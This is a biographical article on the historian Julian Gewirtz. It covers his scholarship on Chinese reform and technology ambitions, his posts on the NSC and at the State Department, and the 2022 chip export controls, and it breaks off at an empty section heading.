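# Julian Gewirtz: historian of China and White House official

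## Who is Julian Gewirtz, and how did he come to work on China?

Julian Gewirtz is an American historian of modern China who served in the Biden administration for four years, finally as Senior Director for China and Taiwan Affairs at the National Security Council (NSC). His work includes the history of China's technological ambitions. *The Futurists of Beijing* (Gewirtz, 2019) traced how Zhao Ziyang, a Chinese leader of the 1980s, responded to a "New Technological Revolution". Two years later Gewirtz was at the White House, helping to make American policy on technology competition with China.

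The NSC is formally a committee, which Congress created in 1947. The president chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense and energy. People also use the name for the White House staff who work for the committee under the national security advisor. These staff advise the president on security and foreign policy. They also coordinate the departments by getting State, Defense, Treasury, Commerce and the intelligence agencies to agree on a position, or by explaining their disagreement clearly enough for the president to settle it. They do not run the departments' programs. For example, the Commerce Department issues most export controls, which limit the sale of certain goods or know-how abroad, even when NSC staff have steered the discussion behind them.

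Gewirtz held two different ranks on that staff. A director handles part of a portfolio, while a senior director leads the team responsible for all of it. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Julian Gewirtz*, a biography from Columbia University, shows the difference in his case. As director for China he led work on technology competition and on coordinating China policy with Europe. As senior director he led the White House team that coordinated American policy on China as a whole. (The biography uses "leading" for both jobs, so the verb alone is no guide to rank.)

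| When | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Facebook | Intern, global expansion |
| 2012 | Alibaba, Hong Kong | Worked under the general counsel on privacy and data use |
| By late 2013 | *Caijing* magazine, Beijing | Intern |
| 2013 | Harvard College | BA in history, *summa cum laude* |
| 2014 | University of Oxford | Master's degree in history |
| 2015–16 | Obama administration | Last post: special advisor for international affairs to the Deputy Secretary of Energy |
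| 2018 | University of Oxford | Doctorate in modern Chinese history |
| Probably 2017–18 | Harvard Kennedy School | Fellow in History and Public Policy |
| By March 2019 to 2020 | Harvard Academy for International and Area Studies | Academy Scholar |
| 2019 | Harvard University | Lecturer on History |
| March–August 2020 | Wilson Center | Wilson China Fellow |
| From 2020 | Council on Foreign Relations | Senior fellow for China studies |
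| 2020–21 | Columbia University | Fellow, China and the World Program; lecturer |
| 2021 to at least late 2022 | NSC | Director for China |
| From about 2023 | State Department | Deputy Coordinator for Global China Affairs |
| Between 2023 and January 2025 | NSC | Senior Advisor to the Principal Deputy National Security Advisor |
| Until January 2025 | NSC | Senior Director for China and Taiwan Affairs |
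| From 2025 | Columbia University | Senior research scholar |

The dates of his government jobs are the least precise of these. The New Republic's *How China Forgot Its Decade of Experimentation*, a book review written after Xi Jinping secured a third term in late 2022, still calls Gewirtz the NSC's director for China. ChinaFile's *Julian B. Gewirtz* lists a conversation with him on March 11, 2025 as a former senior director. His job titles also vary slightly. The 21st Century China Center's *Julian Gewirtz*, which dates from his time at the State Department, gives "Deputy Coordinator for Global China Affairs", which his later biographies shorten to "Deputy China Coordinator". His return to Columbia is easier to date, because the Institute of Global Politics' *Julian Gewirtz and Zongyuan (Zoe) Liu Join Columbia SIPA* (2025) announced it on July 22, 2025.

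### Harvard, Facebook and Alibaba

Gewirtz studied history at Harvard, with English as his secondary field, and was already working on China as an undergraduate. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *2012–2013 Student Prize Recipients* (2013) lists his senior thesis as "River Crossings: The Influence of Western Economists on Chinese Reform, 1978–1988". During those years, the Chinese Communist Party began to loosen central planning and let markets set some prices, and Gewirtz wanted to know what part foreign economists had played. The title probably alludes to "crossing the river by feeling the stones", a Chinese saying that became shorthand for reform by cautious trial and error.

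The thesis won two Harvard prizes. Harvard gave the $4,000 Hoopes Prize to dozens of seniors that year. The $250 Washburn Prize is better evidence of how historians rated the work, since it goes to the best thesis on a historical subject. Gewirtz shared it with another student, who wrote about medical malpractice in Republican China. According to the Harvard History Department's *Julian Gewirtz '13* (2016), Professor Erez Manela advised the thesis, and it grew into Gewirtz's first book, *Unlikely Partners*. The book covers a longer period than the thesis, 1976–1993.

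The best evidence of why Gewirtz chose China is what he told the Harvard Gazette as a senior, when he won a Rhodes Scholarship. In *Six from Harvard win Rhodes* (2012), he called the country's re-emergence and modernization "a world-historic event" that he wanted to study and write about. He also hoped "eventually to become a participant in the development of U.S.-China relations", so his later move into government followed an aim he had stated before he had a degree.

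According to the Rhodes Trust's profile of him, reproduced by timpanogos.blog (2012), Gewirtz spoke fluent Mandarin as a student, had founded and directed a program connecting young Americans and young Chinese, wrote on China for the Huffington Post and had a column in the *Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper. He was also publisher of the *Harvard Advocate*, a student literary magazine, and won an Academy of American Poets Prize in his final year. He has continued to write poetry and published a collection in 2022.

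The same profile mentions work for Facebook and for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *25 Under 25* (2013), a list of rising figures in US–China relations from the Yale student magazine *China Hands*, gives more detail. Gewirtz interned at Facebook in 2011, working on its global expansion. In 2012 he worked on privacy and data-use policies for Alibaba in Hong Kong, reporting directly to the company's general counsel (its chief lawyer). He also interned at *Caijing*, a business magazine in Beijing, but the date is uncertain. The internship appears in the *China Hands* list but not in the Rhodes profile of November 2012, a year earlier, so it may have taken place in 2013, though the Rhodes profile may have left it out.

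Gewirtz held these jobs as an undergraduate, and nothing in the biographies suggests that he shaped policy at either company. Still, not many China historians have worked on data policy inside a large Chinese internet company, even briefly. By 2018 the Overseas Young Chinese Forum was describing these jobs only as work at "American and Chinese technology companies", and the short biographies from his years in government leave them out.

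### Oxford and the Energy Department

The Rhodes Trust chose Gewirtz as one of 32 American scholars from 838 candidates endorsed by their universities. Lee (2012), in *Seniors Chosen as Rhodes Scholars*, reported for the *Crimson* that he meant to continue with Chinese history. He planned to take two one-year master's degrees at Oxford, the first in global and imperial history and the second in modern Chinese studies. He seems to have changed his mind about the second. HuffPost's *Julian Baird Gewirtz*, a biography from about 2016, lists a master's degree in history in 2014 and then describes him as a doctoral candidate, but does not mention a degree in Chinese studies.

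He first worked in government during his doctorate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes New Fellows on Global Health and on China* states that he was on leave from Oxford from 2015 to 2016 to serve in the Obama administration, "concluding" as special advisor for international affairs to the deputy secretary of energy. That word implies he held at least one earlier post in the administration, but his biographies do not name it. They also do not describe his work for the deputy secretary, so it is unclear how much of it concerned China.

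While still a graduate student, Gewirtz worked for Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the deputy secretary of energy. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Dr. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall* identifies her as the department's second in command, in office since October 2014. The department looks after the American nuclear stockpile and runs a network of national laboratories, so its leaders often deal with foreign governments. Sherwood-Randall had also been an NSC senior director, for European affairs, from 2009 to 2013, a rank Gewirtz would later reach.

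Back at Oxford, he finished a doctoral thesis on a different subject from his undergraduate one. His first book, *Unlikely Partners*, was already out by then and does not derive from his doctoral thesis. The thesis is about high politics in China from 1980 to 1989, and centers on Zhao Ziyang, who was premier from 1980 to 1987 and then general secretary of the Communist Party until 1989. The Party purged Zhao that year after he opposed the use of force against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and it cut him out of its official history. He spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

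Gewirtz (2018), in *Zhao Ziyang and the elite politics of the People's Republic of China*, argued that this erasure had also misled historians outside China, who had credited the reforms of the 1980s to Deng Xiaoping, the country's most powerful leader. Gewirtz argued that the program China followed owed far more to Zhao's ideas and policymaking than most histories had allowed. He made this case for urban and industrial reform, science and technology policy, and the Party's official ideology. He also argued that China could have taken several different paths during the decade, and that the outcome depended on a contest among leaders and ideas.

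Oxford's record of Gewirtz's thesis lists a deposit date of July 23, 2018. A library catalog entry for the thesis also lists "R. Mitter", presumably as supervisor. This is presumably Rana Mitter, a historian of modern China then at Oxford.

The thesis matters to his later work because it covers technology. *The Futurists of Beijing*, his article from the following year, also centers on Zhao, particularly his technology policies. This suggests that Gewirtz's interest in China's technological ambitions owes more to his research on Zhao than to his time at Facebook and Alibaba, though the two may well have reinforced each other.

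### Harvard, Columbia and the think tanks

Gewirtz was back at Harvard before he had his doctorate. A notice for the Overseas Young Chinese Forum's 2018 annual meeting, where he was to speak about Western economists and Chinese reform, lists him as both a doctoral candidate and a Fellow in History and Public Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. The fellowship most likely covered the academic year 2017–18. By March 2019 he had moved to the Harvard Academy for International and Area Studies, which supports early-career scholars. His journal article of that month lists him as an Academy Scholar and "Lecturer on History", Harvard's form of the title, though later biographies use "Lecturer in History". The Wilson Center's *Julian Gewirtz* dates the lectureship to 2019.

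In these years he began to address people outside his field about technology. He edited an issue on China for *Logic*, a technology magazine. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Julian Gewirtz* lists his appearance in an April 2019 video on whether innovation can succeed under the direction of an authoritarian state. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, then chose him for the first class of its China Fellowship, with a term from March to August 2020. His project, "Catch Up and Surpass", was about technology's place in China's pursuit of wealth and power. The title translates *ganchao*, the Communist Party's long-standing aim of matching and then overtaking the leading countries. Gewirtz kept his Harvard post during the fellowship.

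In 2020 he left Harvard to become senior fellow for China studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organization in New York. He probably started that summer, since the Council announced that he would start immediately and that two colleagues would follow in September. He was to study China's domestic evolution and its effect on the rest of the world, and to host a series of roundtables on the subject.

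He took up posts at Columbia for the same academic year, but sources give conflicting titles for them. The Council's notice lists him as a research scholar at the Columbia-Harvard China and the World Program and, separately, a lecturer at Columbia. ICAS's *Julian Gewirtz*, an entry in a tracker of Biden appointees, combines the two and lists him as a lecturer for the program. The China and the World Program's own *Julian Gewirtz* lists a joint fellowship of the program and Columbia's Weatherhead East Asian Institute, and is probably the most reliable source for the formal title. That institute is separate from the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs, the home of the Harvard Academy, though the shared name makes some of his biographies confusing to compare. Gewirtz worked closely with the program's director, Thomas Christensen, a professor of international relations.

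The Columbia program and the Council list Gewirtz's terms as 2020–21 or open-ended, but he cannot have spent the whole academic year at either. He joined the NSC as director for China in early 2021, after Joe Biden took office on January 20 and less than eight years after his Harvard degree.

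## What did he argue about China's history and its pursuit of technology?

When Gewirtz joined the NSC in early 2021, he had published one history of China's reform era and a second was forthcoming. Both books challenged the Communist Party's account of how China changed after Mao Zedong died in 1976. The Party credits its own wisdom, whereas Gewirtz found that its leaders borrowed heavily from foreigners and disagreed about which direction to take. His writing on technology grew out of this research but focuses on an aim the Party has held since the 1950s.

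### The two histories

Mao's government kept out non-Marxist economics for nearly three decades. In *Unlikely Partners*, Gewirtz (2017) reconstructed how Mao's successors sought economic advice from abroad. They consulted the American Nobel laureates Milton Friedman, an advocate of free markets, and James Tobin. They also heard from World Bank officials and from East European economists who knew planned economies firsthand, such as János Kornai of Hungary and Ota Šik of Czechoslovakia.

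Some of these guests were difficult to deal with. Yang Peixin, on the Chinese side, remembered Friedman as "extraordinarily stubborn" and convinced that socialism had failed everywhere. The Chinese wanted his knowledge of inflation, but found that he also brought his politics. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the episode in the Marginal Revolution post *Unlikely Partners, on the history of Chinese economic reform* (2016) and called the book a "tour de force".

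SMU's *Reformers and Internationalists Are Likely Partners in China* (2017) quotes a review in which Hiroki Takeuchi drew the larger lesson that China's prosperity began with internationalism, not nationalism. A history of economic advice can't prove so broad a claim. Zhao Ziyang, for example, had let farming families in Sichuan manage their own plots before he became premier and before Party leaders endorsed the idea.

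Economists disagree about how much the foreign advice mattered. An essay in Noema sets Gewirtz's book against the view of Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, that nobody can name a Western economist who was instrumental in China's reforms. The essay sides with Gewirtz. Isabella Weber, who reviewed *Unlikely Partners* for the *China Quarterly*, later wrote a history of the same debates, *How China Escaped Shock Therapy*. As Andreas, in *Paths Not Taken*, summarizes it, Western theorists and East European émigrés nearly persuaded Beijing to adopt "shock therapy", which means freeing prices and markets very quickly, and China did better because it resisted. (Her account has critics too: ACAES's *Review of Weber, How China Escaped Shock Therapy* calls it painstaking but "fundamentally flawed".)

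Weber's account is compatible with much of Gewirtz's, because China's leaders must have heard the foreigners' advice to come close to taking it. There is strong evidence that they listened. How much of their final policy came from the foreigners is less clear, and there is still some reason to share Rodrik's doubt about that.

*Never Turn Back* came out in 2022, while Gewirtz was in government. The title comes from a hike Deng Xiaoping took in Guangdong in January 1984. According to Gewirtz's summary of the book, someone warned Deng that the path ahead was steep and treacherous, and Deng replied, "Never turn back." The book builds on the argument of Gewirtz's doctoral thesis that Zhao Ziyang did much of what the Party now credits to Deng. It adds a fuller account of the debates of the 1980s and of how the Party buried them.

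Those debates reached the top of the Party. In 1987 Zhao assembled a team that privately heard experts describe other political systems, including Western ones. The team considered removing Party cells from some institutions and letting provincial congresses choose between candidates for governor. Deng warned Zhao not to imitate the West, and Zhao's final proposals were modest. They included a civil service and more authority for managers outside the Party.

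After Zhao fell in 1989, the Party set about removing him from the record. *The Poet and the Historian* (Knight, 2023) describes the instructions Gewirtz found, under which propaganda officials were to erase Zhao's name, image and words and could mention only his misdeeds. They took his photograph out of reprints and stopped or destroyed biographies. The New Republic recounts that when he died in 2005, the *People's Daily* put the news on page four, under an article about post-tsunami inspections. Historians had long suspected a cover-up on this scale, but Gewirtz could show it from the Party's own documents, which makes this the best-supported part of the book.

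His account of the path China did not take is more open to dispute. In *The Alternate History of China*, a review of the book for *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Andrew Nathan (2022) praised the research but argued that Zhao's fall was inevitable, because a party that claims an infallible ideology cannot allow independent politics and survive. He also cited interviews from Zhao's years under house arrest, which he thought Gewirtz had missed. In them, Zhao said that in the late 1980s he had believed the Party's leading position could not change.

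That quotation is evidence that Zhao was not a democrat, but Gewirtz did not quite claim that he was. As Jaivin (2022) points out in *China's forgotten reformer*, Gewirtz cautioned that the reformers were not "inborn liberal democrats" and that Zhao often endorsed "methods of dictatorship". In the China Gewirtz imagined, the Party could still be in charge, with freer courts and newspapers. So he and Nathan disagree about whether a half-open system could have lasted. Since nobody can rerun 1989 to find out, Nathan's "inevitable" is as much a guess as Gewirtz's optimism.

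The New Republic's reviewer made the narrower criticism that Gewirtz may have given Zhao too much of the credit, because Zhao's associates and relatives had smuggled out his papers for publication in Hong Kong and nothing similar exists for Hu Yaobang, his predecessor as general secretary. Jaivin, who called the book "a landmark work of historical scholarship", also thought that Hu would need a book of his own. This seems fair. Gewirtz was enthusiastic about Zhao's papers from the start, writing in a 2016 comment for ChinaFile that they would help restore Zhao to "his rightful place" in the history of reform.

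Knight thought *Never Turn Back* deserved to become the definitive history of its subject, though she acknowledged that some readers would question its hopeful ending. She reviewed it alongside *Your Face My Flag* (2022), Gewirtz's first collection of poems, about Chinese dissidents, factory labor and love between men. One of the longer poems is about Xu Lizhi, a worker and poet who made iPhones at a Foxconn plant in Shenzhen and died by suicide.

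### Toffler and the "New Technological Revolution"

While working on the foreign economists, Gewirtz kept coming across the name of Alvin Toffler, an American who wrote best sellers about the future. He said this on a podcast summarized in The China Project's *Julian Gewirtz on futurist Alvin Toffler*. It led him to write his 2019 article on Toffler and Zhao in the *Journal of Asian Studies*, which connects his two histories to his writing on technology.

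In *The Third Wave* (1980), Toffler divided history into an age of farming, an age of industry and a coming age of information. On October 9, 1983, Zhao told a meeting of senior officials that a "New Technological Revolution" was coming, and cited Toffler's view that poor countries might reach the information age without first completing the industrial one. The idea was welcome in China, whose leaders often said that the country had missed the Industrial Revolution. Zhao set up research groups to work out a policy.

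The Party's conservatives saw a danger in Toffler's three waves, which a propaganda bulletin in February 1984 described as meant to replace the Marxist theory of revolution. The Party briefly banned Toffler's book. After the ban lapsed, Chinese publishers printed as many as a million copies by 1988.

Gewirtz argued that this enthusiasm had lasting results, above all the 863 Program, a state fund for research in seven fields including biotechnology, space and information technology. Its name refers to March 1986, when four scientists wrote to Deng to propose it. Deng replied two days later, telling "Comrade Ziyang" to take charge. Many historians had quoted an edited version of the reply that leaves out Zhao's name and assignment, so they credited the program to Deng alone.

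The uncut note is good evidence for Zhao's role but weaker evidence for Toffler's. Zhao's speech also drew on another American futurist, John Naisbitt, and on Japanese reporting about technology, and China was trying to acquire foreign technology well before anyone in Beijing had read *The Third Wave*. Toffler probably gave Zhao a vocabulary and a reason for confidence more than a plan. Gewirtz noted that in 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a global center of AI innovation by 2030, but he only asked whether such strategies derive partly from the 1980s.

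### "Catch up and surpass"

A few months later, Gewirtz (2019) made a bolder argument in *China's Long March to Technological Supremacy*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2019. He wrote that the Party had been working toward China's technological rise since Mao's time, under the slogan *ganchao*, or "catch up and surpass". He was responding to American politicians who were treating that rise as a sudden shock.

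The slogan came from the Soviet Union, whose leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared in 1957 that it would catch up with and surpass the United States. Mao adopted the phrase while China was receiving a great deal of Soviet technical help, but he was also impatient for China to develop faster than the Soviet Union. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialize and collectivize the country, and announced that "politics and technology must be unified". The campaign ended in a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

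China's leaders kept the goal after the disaster. In 1975 Premier Zhou Enlai promised to bring Chinese agriculture, industry, defense, and science and technology to the front ranks of the world by 2000. Mao and Zhou died the next year, and their successors, Hua Guofeng and Deng, tried to reach the goal by importing more than $15 billion worth of advanced technology. That plan also failed, because of debt and careless decisions.

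Deng's next approach combined market reform with industrial policy and an opening to foreign business. The Party brought back people it had purged in the Cultural Revolution, sent delegations abroad to look for ideas, and encouraged foreign companies to share equipment and know-how. Private businesses joined in. Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded Huawei in 1987 and reverse-engineered foreign network hardware. Over the next two decades, state banks lent the company tens of billions, while the government made foreign companies hand over know-how in joint ventures and its spies stole trade secrets. In 2013 Xi Jinping, newly in power, told officials that China needed an "asymmetrical strategy" to "catch up and surpass" the West.

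The Party's ultimate aim was self-reliance, an end to China's dependence on foreign technology and supplies. Gewirtz saw a paradox in how it pursued that aim mainly with foreign technology and expertise. Chinese leaders seem to have understood borrowing as a stage on the way to independence, which makes the paradox less strange. In Gewirtz's account, Xi believes that copying was mostly enough for China to catch up with the West, but that China can surpass it only through its own inventions.

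AI was one of the fields in which Gewirtz expected the Party to test this. He thought Chinese laboratories had an edge from cheap state-backed capital, excellent researchers, close ties between civilian and military work, and looser norms. He also cited a think tank's finding that Chinese developers might benefit from fewer limits on experiments with new systems. He saw Xinjiang, where the state was using such technology to control the Uighurs, as an example of the harm this freedom caused, and he feared that "smart city" and social credit systems would extend large-scale surveillance. Toffler, by contrast, had predicted that the spread of computers might weaken a totalitarian state, according to a 2025 essay in The New York Review of Books, which treats China as the place where he was most wrong.

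Gewirtz saw Made in China 2025 as the current form of *ganchao*. It was Xi's plan for Chinese companies to control their home market in fields such as robotics, AI and medical devices. Chinese officials had played the plan down during trade talks with Washington, but Gewirtz judged that it was continuing in substance.

His case depends on how much one can infer from a slogan. Zhao used it in 1983 and Xi in 2013, so the ambition clearly lasted, but the policies changed. Mao wanted technology to serve politics and thought willpower could deliver it, while Zhao treated it as a long-term job for experts, with economic growth as the purpose. Gewirtz made this contrast himself in the Toffler article, where he warned against overstating the parallels with Mao. The *Foreign Affairs* essay gives these differences less space. In the Wilson Center's *Catch Up and Surpass*, the outline of his 2020 research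 project, he wrote of "surprising continuities" across the century.

Institutions are better evidence of continuity than words. The 863 Program outlived Zhao's purge, and Deng publicly endorsed it in 1991. Nathan, who disagreed with Gewirtz about much else, argued that the program had become Made in China 2025. Gewirtz also makes a stronger claim in the essay, that Chinese leaders see technological progress as an ideological end in itself, proof that the country has recovered its greatness. This is difficult to test, because any large, poor country with powerful rivals would want advanced technology and might well have made many of the same choices without Marx or Mao.

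Gewirtz also answered critics who thought state-led innovation would mostly waste money. He conceded that government-steered investment had produced waste and huge oversupply, and that heavy-handed officials hindered small entrepreneurs and researchers. But he argued that Chinese leaders had shown "persistence and ingenuity" in getting around such obstacles, and tended to do whatever it took "to make the hype real".

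This is a convincing answer to people who expected China to give up. It answers the charge of waste less well, because persistence can make waste worse, and the history he recounts includes the Great Leap Forward. He did not compare what the state spent with what it got. Events since then have supported him more than the skeptics. The 2025 essay on Toffler already described China as America's leading competitor in AI, though it is still unclear how much of that progress is due to the state.

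### What he recommended in 2019

Gewirtz accepted that the United States and China were already in a technological race, and he wanted rules for it. He did not want an all-out rivalry, which he thought would be immensely costly and destructive.

Some of his proposals were defensive. He called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investments in American companies, well beyond the usual reach of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. He also proposed examining Chinese companies' operations in the United States and American companies' operations in China, such as Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley and Google's in Beijing.

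At the same time, he urged Washington to open talks with China as soon as possible on common rules for emerging technologies. He cited as precedent the similar agreements the United States reached with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. To prepare for these talks and coordinate policy at home, he suggested turning the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy into a National Emerging Technology Council, which would overlap with the National Security Council and the National Economic Council.

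He expected "decoupling", the separation of the two countries' technology sectors, to continue where commercial and military uses were hardest to tell apart. Elsewhere he advised policymakers to distinguish between Chinese industries led by private companies and those dominated by the state. His own account of Huawei shows how hard that would be. The company began as a private business and grew on state loans, and he wrote that its work "clearly serves" the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, even if the state had not compromised it. He did not explain how officials should classify such a company.

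Above all, he argued that holding China back was no substitute for investing at home. He called the Trump administration's attempts to cut the National Science Foundation and other research budgets "profoundly self-defeating". He wanted more public money for science, along with better education, infrastructure and immigration policy.

Gewirtz also warned in the essay that if China's rulers felt their technological rise was under threat, they would probably react "more forcefully and uncompromisingly than policymakers may expect". He pointed to their response when Washington tried to keep Huawei from dominating 5G wireless networks. The warning follows from his account of China's history, because leaders who see technology as the measure of national recovery will not treat restrictions on it as an ordinary trade dispute. But it is in tension with some of his own proposals, since Beijing could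 easily see closer scrutiny of Chinese companies as such a threat.

### The two essays of 2020

Gewirtz's *The Chinese Reassessment of Interdependence*, published in the journal *China Leadership Monitor* in June 2020, examined how Chinese officials and scholars were responding to American pressure. It described three ways that Chinese leaders see their economic ties with the United States: as an engine of growth, a source of risk and a source of leverage over others. Growth had come first for decades, but under Xi, leaders were giving more weight to risk and leverage.

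The turning point was 2018, when the US Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that relied on the United States for about a quarter of its components. President Trump later lifted the ban, but it had already shown the danger of a chokepoint, an input that one country controls and can withhold. Xi responded by pushing China to make more at home and trade more with countries other than the United States. Made in China 2025 aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in ten core technologies. When American tariffs cut Chinese exports to the United States by roughly 20 percent in 2019, sales to other markets kept total exports steady.

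China was using its own chokepoints, notably its huge domestic market. When South Korea accepted an American missile defense system, China punished it, costing the Korean economy about $15.6 billion. Gewirtz thought Beijing may have miscalculated, because such episodes persuaded other governments, including the American one, that depending on China was risky.

He found that Chinese views differed. Some scholars wanted to reduce dependence on the United States quickly, and others wanted to use it as a weapon in the trade war. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, called decoupling "dangerous" and hoped that American companies would keep the two countries connected. But even longtime supporters of integration had become worried. Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, warned that a "financial war" would come next.

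The essay's most important point for American policy is that the United States can lose its leverage over China. China was still deeply vulnerable, so the United States could do it severe harm by withholding technology or trade. But that leverage would shrink as China replaced American suppliers. Gewirtz argued that many arrangements between total openness and total closure were workable, though he did not propose a formula for when to use the leverage.

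In *China Thinks America Is Losing*, published in *Foreign Affairs* that autumn, Gewirtz (2020) argued that Chinese leaders believed the United States was declining fast and lashing out at China as it fell. He wrote that Trump's policies had confirmed this belief and pushed China further toward state control and self-reliance, the opposite of their stated aims. He described China as "not deglobalizing as much as it is de-Americanizing". It still needed foreign companies for the most advanced chips, including those used for AI, but Xi had pledged another $1.4 trillion for technological infrastructure.

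Both essays rely heavily on what Chinese officials, academics and state media said in public. This is a limitation because the Party decides what people in China may print, as Gewirtz had shown in his work on Zhao. He partly made up for it by quoting people who disagreed with one another and, in one case, an economist close to the Party elite who had spoken to him privately. That economist and many of his colleagues had at first welcomed the trade war because they thought it would revive market reform.

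Gewirtz argued that China could be influenced. Showing that the United States could recover might work, he thought, but reassuring Beijing would not. He called for controlling the pandemic, funding research, welcoming immigrants and working with allies to punish the theft of intellectual property. He thought the United States should leave supply chains that made it unacceptably vulnerable, such as those for critical medical goods, and diversify those where the danger was smaller. He also wanted the two governments to negotiate red lines and ways to manage a crisis over cyberwar or the South China Sea.

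His own account of the past only partly supports this hope. He noted that the Party's faith in American decline wavered after the Soviet collapse left the United States as the only superpower, then revived with the 2008 financial crisis. A visibly stronger America might therefore make Beijing more cautious abroad. But in the 1990s, when American power was at its height, the Party was lending to Huawei, demanding technology from foreign partners and recruiting scientists overseas, so there is little reason to think an American recovery would make it stop trying to catch up.

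## What did he do in the Biden administration?

Gewirtz worked for the Biden administration from early 2021 until it ended in January 2025. He began and finished on the China team at the National Security Council (NSC). In between, he worked at the State Department and as an advisor to the second-ranking official on the NSC staff. His first job included technology competition with China, but he never ran the NSC's technology office. His posts are well documented, but there is much less evidence of what he did in them. He is not among the people named in official accounts of the period's main technology measures.

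### The four posts

Gewirtz was a director for China by March 10, 2021, the date on his entry in the Institute for China-America Studies' *Biden Administration International Affairs Personnel Tracker*. The Wire China's *Biden's China Team* (2021), a chart from the same month, lists both Gewirtz and Rush Doshi as China directors. A January 2022 staff list from the institute names Laura Rosenberger as senior director for China, so Gewirtz presumably reported to her. She ranked below Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Indo-Pacific policy, and Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor.

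His second post was in the State Department's Office of China Coordination, or "China House", which Secretary of State Antony Blinken opened on December 16, 2022. The State Department's *Secretary Blinken Launches the Office of China Coordination* (2022) gave the office's purpose as managing competition with China responsibly. The office replaced the department's China desk and brought in China experts from elsewhere in the department to work with every regional bureau and with specialists in security, economics and technology. Rick Waters, a deputy assistant secretary of state, oversaw it, according to the Cyprus Mail's *State Department launches China House amid rivalry with Beijing* (2022).

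Gewirtz became deputy coordinator for Global China Affairs, a job that covered China's activity in the rest of the world. He probably moved in early 2023, since a podcast host said that March that he had "recently joined" the department. According to ChinaFile, he managed a global team of diplomats and analysts. The office also had a deputy coordinator for bilateral affairs, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Anny Vu*.

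His biographies do not say whom he reported to there, but it was most likely Waters and then Mark Lambert, whom the department named head of the office in September 2023. The Standard's *State Dept names veteran diplomat Mark Lambert as top China policy official* mentions criticism that China House had added layers to an already complex decision-making process. Gewirtz was still in the job that November, when he was due to speak at Harvard.

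He then returned to the White House as senior advisor to Jon Finer, the principal deputy national security advisor. Finer led the government's crisis management and its process for making national security decisions, according to the American Academy in Berlin. Gewirtz's biographies say he advised senior White House leaders on "the full range" of national security and foreign policy, so his job covered more than China.

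His last post, senior director for China and Taiwan affairs, was the most senior of the four and may have been among the shortest. Radio Free Asia's *Top Biden China adviser steps down from role* reports that Sarah Beran replaced Rosenberger as head of the China team in early 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sarah Beran*, a speaker's page for a 2024 event, still lists her as senior director. Gewirtz therefore took over in 2024 at the earliest, though his biographies do not give the month, and led the team for about a year at most. His third and fourth posts both fell within the roughly 14 months between November 2023 and January 2025.

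### Who led on technology?

Tarun Chhabra was in charge of technology at the NSC, as senior director for technology and national security. He now heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic. According to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he coordinated American strategy for technology competition with China from 2021 to 2025. He also led work on policy for export controls and for inbound and outbound investment. His office had its own director for semiconductors, AI and quantum computing, a post that IFP's *Saif Khan* lists among Khan's former jobs.

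This overlaps with Gewirtz's biography at the Center on Global Energy Policy, which describes him as "leading work on U.S.-China technology competition" as director for China. Both descriptions can be true, because the NSC has teams for regions and teams for subjects, and a question like chip exports to China belongs to both. Gewirtz probably led the China team's share of the work, while Chhabra's office led the policy itself. Chhabra spoke for the NSC on the subject at a Brookings Institution event on September 30, 2022 (recorded in Brookings' *Global China*, 2022), a week before the administration announced its most important technology measure.

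### The chip controls

In August 2022, officials privately told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it would need a license to sell two of its best products, the A100 and H100, to China. China was holding military exercises around Taiwan that month. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) quotes an official who said that the controls were not a direct response to the exercises, but that the exercises "clarified" the need to act quickly. On September 16, Sullivan said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

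The Commerce Department published the rules on October 7. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out, they restricted three things:

- **Chips:** exporters needed a license to send China the most advanced computing chips, or components for its supercomputers.
- **Chipmaking equipment:** they also needed one to supply Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or comparably advanced memory chips. (Smaller numbers mean a more advanced process.)
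- **Expertise:** American citizens and residents could not help such factories develop or produce chips without a license.

The bureau argued that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "continuous churn of updates" to the rules through 2024. In October 2023 the department extended the controls to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In December 2024 it added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

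The bureau's announcement of the original rules quotes three Commerce officials and does not mention Gewirtz. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called Sullivan an architect of the rules. Gewirtz was director for China at the time, with technology competition in his portfolio, so he probably took part in the discussions, but there is no public evidence of what he proposed, supported or opposed. He has even less connection to the 2023 revision, since he was then at the State Department working on China's activity in other countries. By December 2024 he was back at the White House, perhaps already as senior director, but again no evidence ties him to the details.

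### Coordination with Europe

The US-EU Trade and Technology Council comes closest to combining the two halves of his first job. President Biden and the leaders of the European Union created it in June 2021, and it first met in Pittsburgh that September. Its working groups dealt with export controls, investment screening, technology standards and supply chains. China was an obvious concern in all of these, although the first joint statement criticized "non-market" trade practices without naming China.

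The secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative led the American side. Officials at Gewirtz's level prepare such meetings, and he may well have helped with this one. That is a guess, since his biographies mention "transatlantic coordination on China" but not the council.

### The AI talks and the nuclear statement

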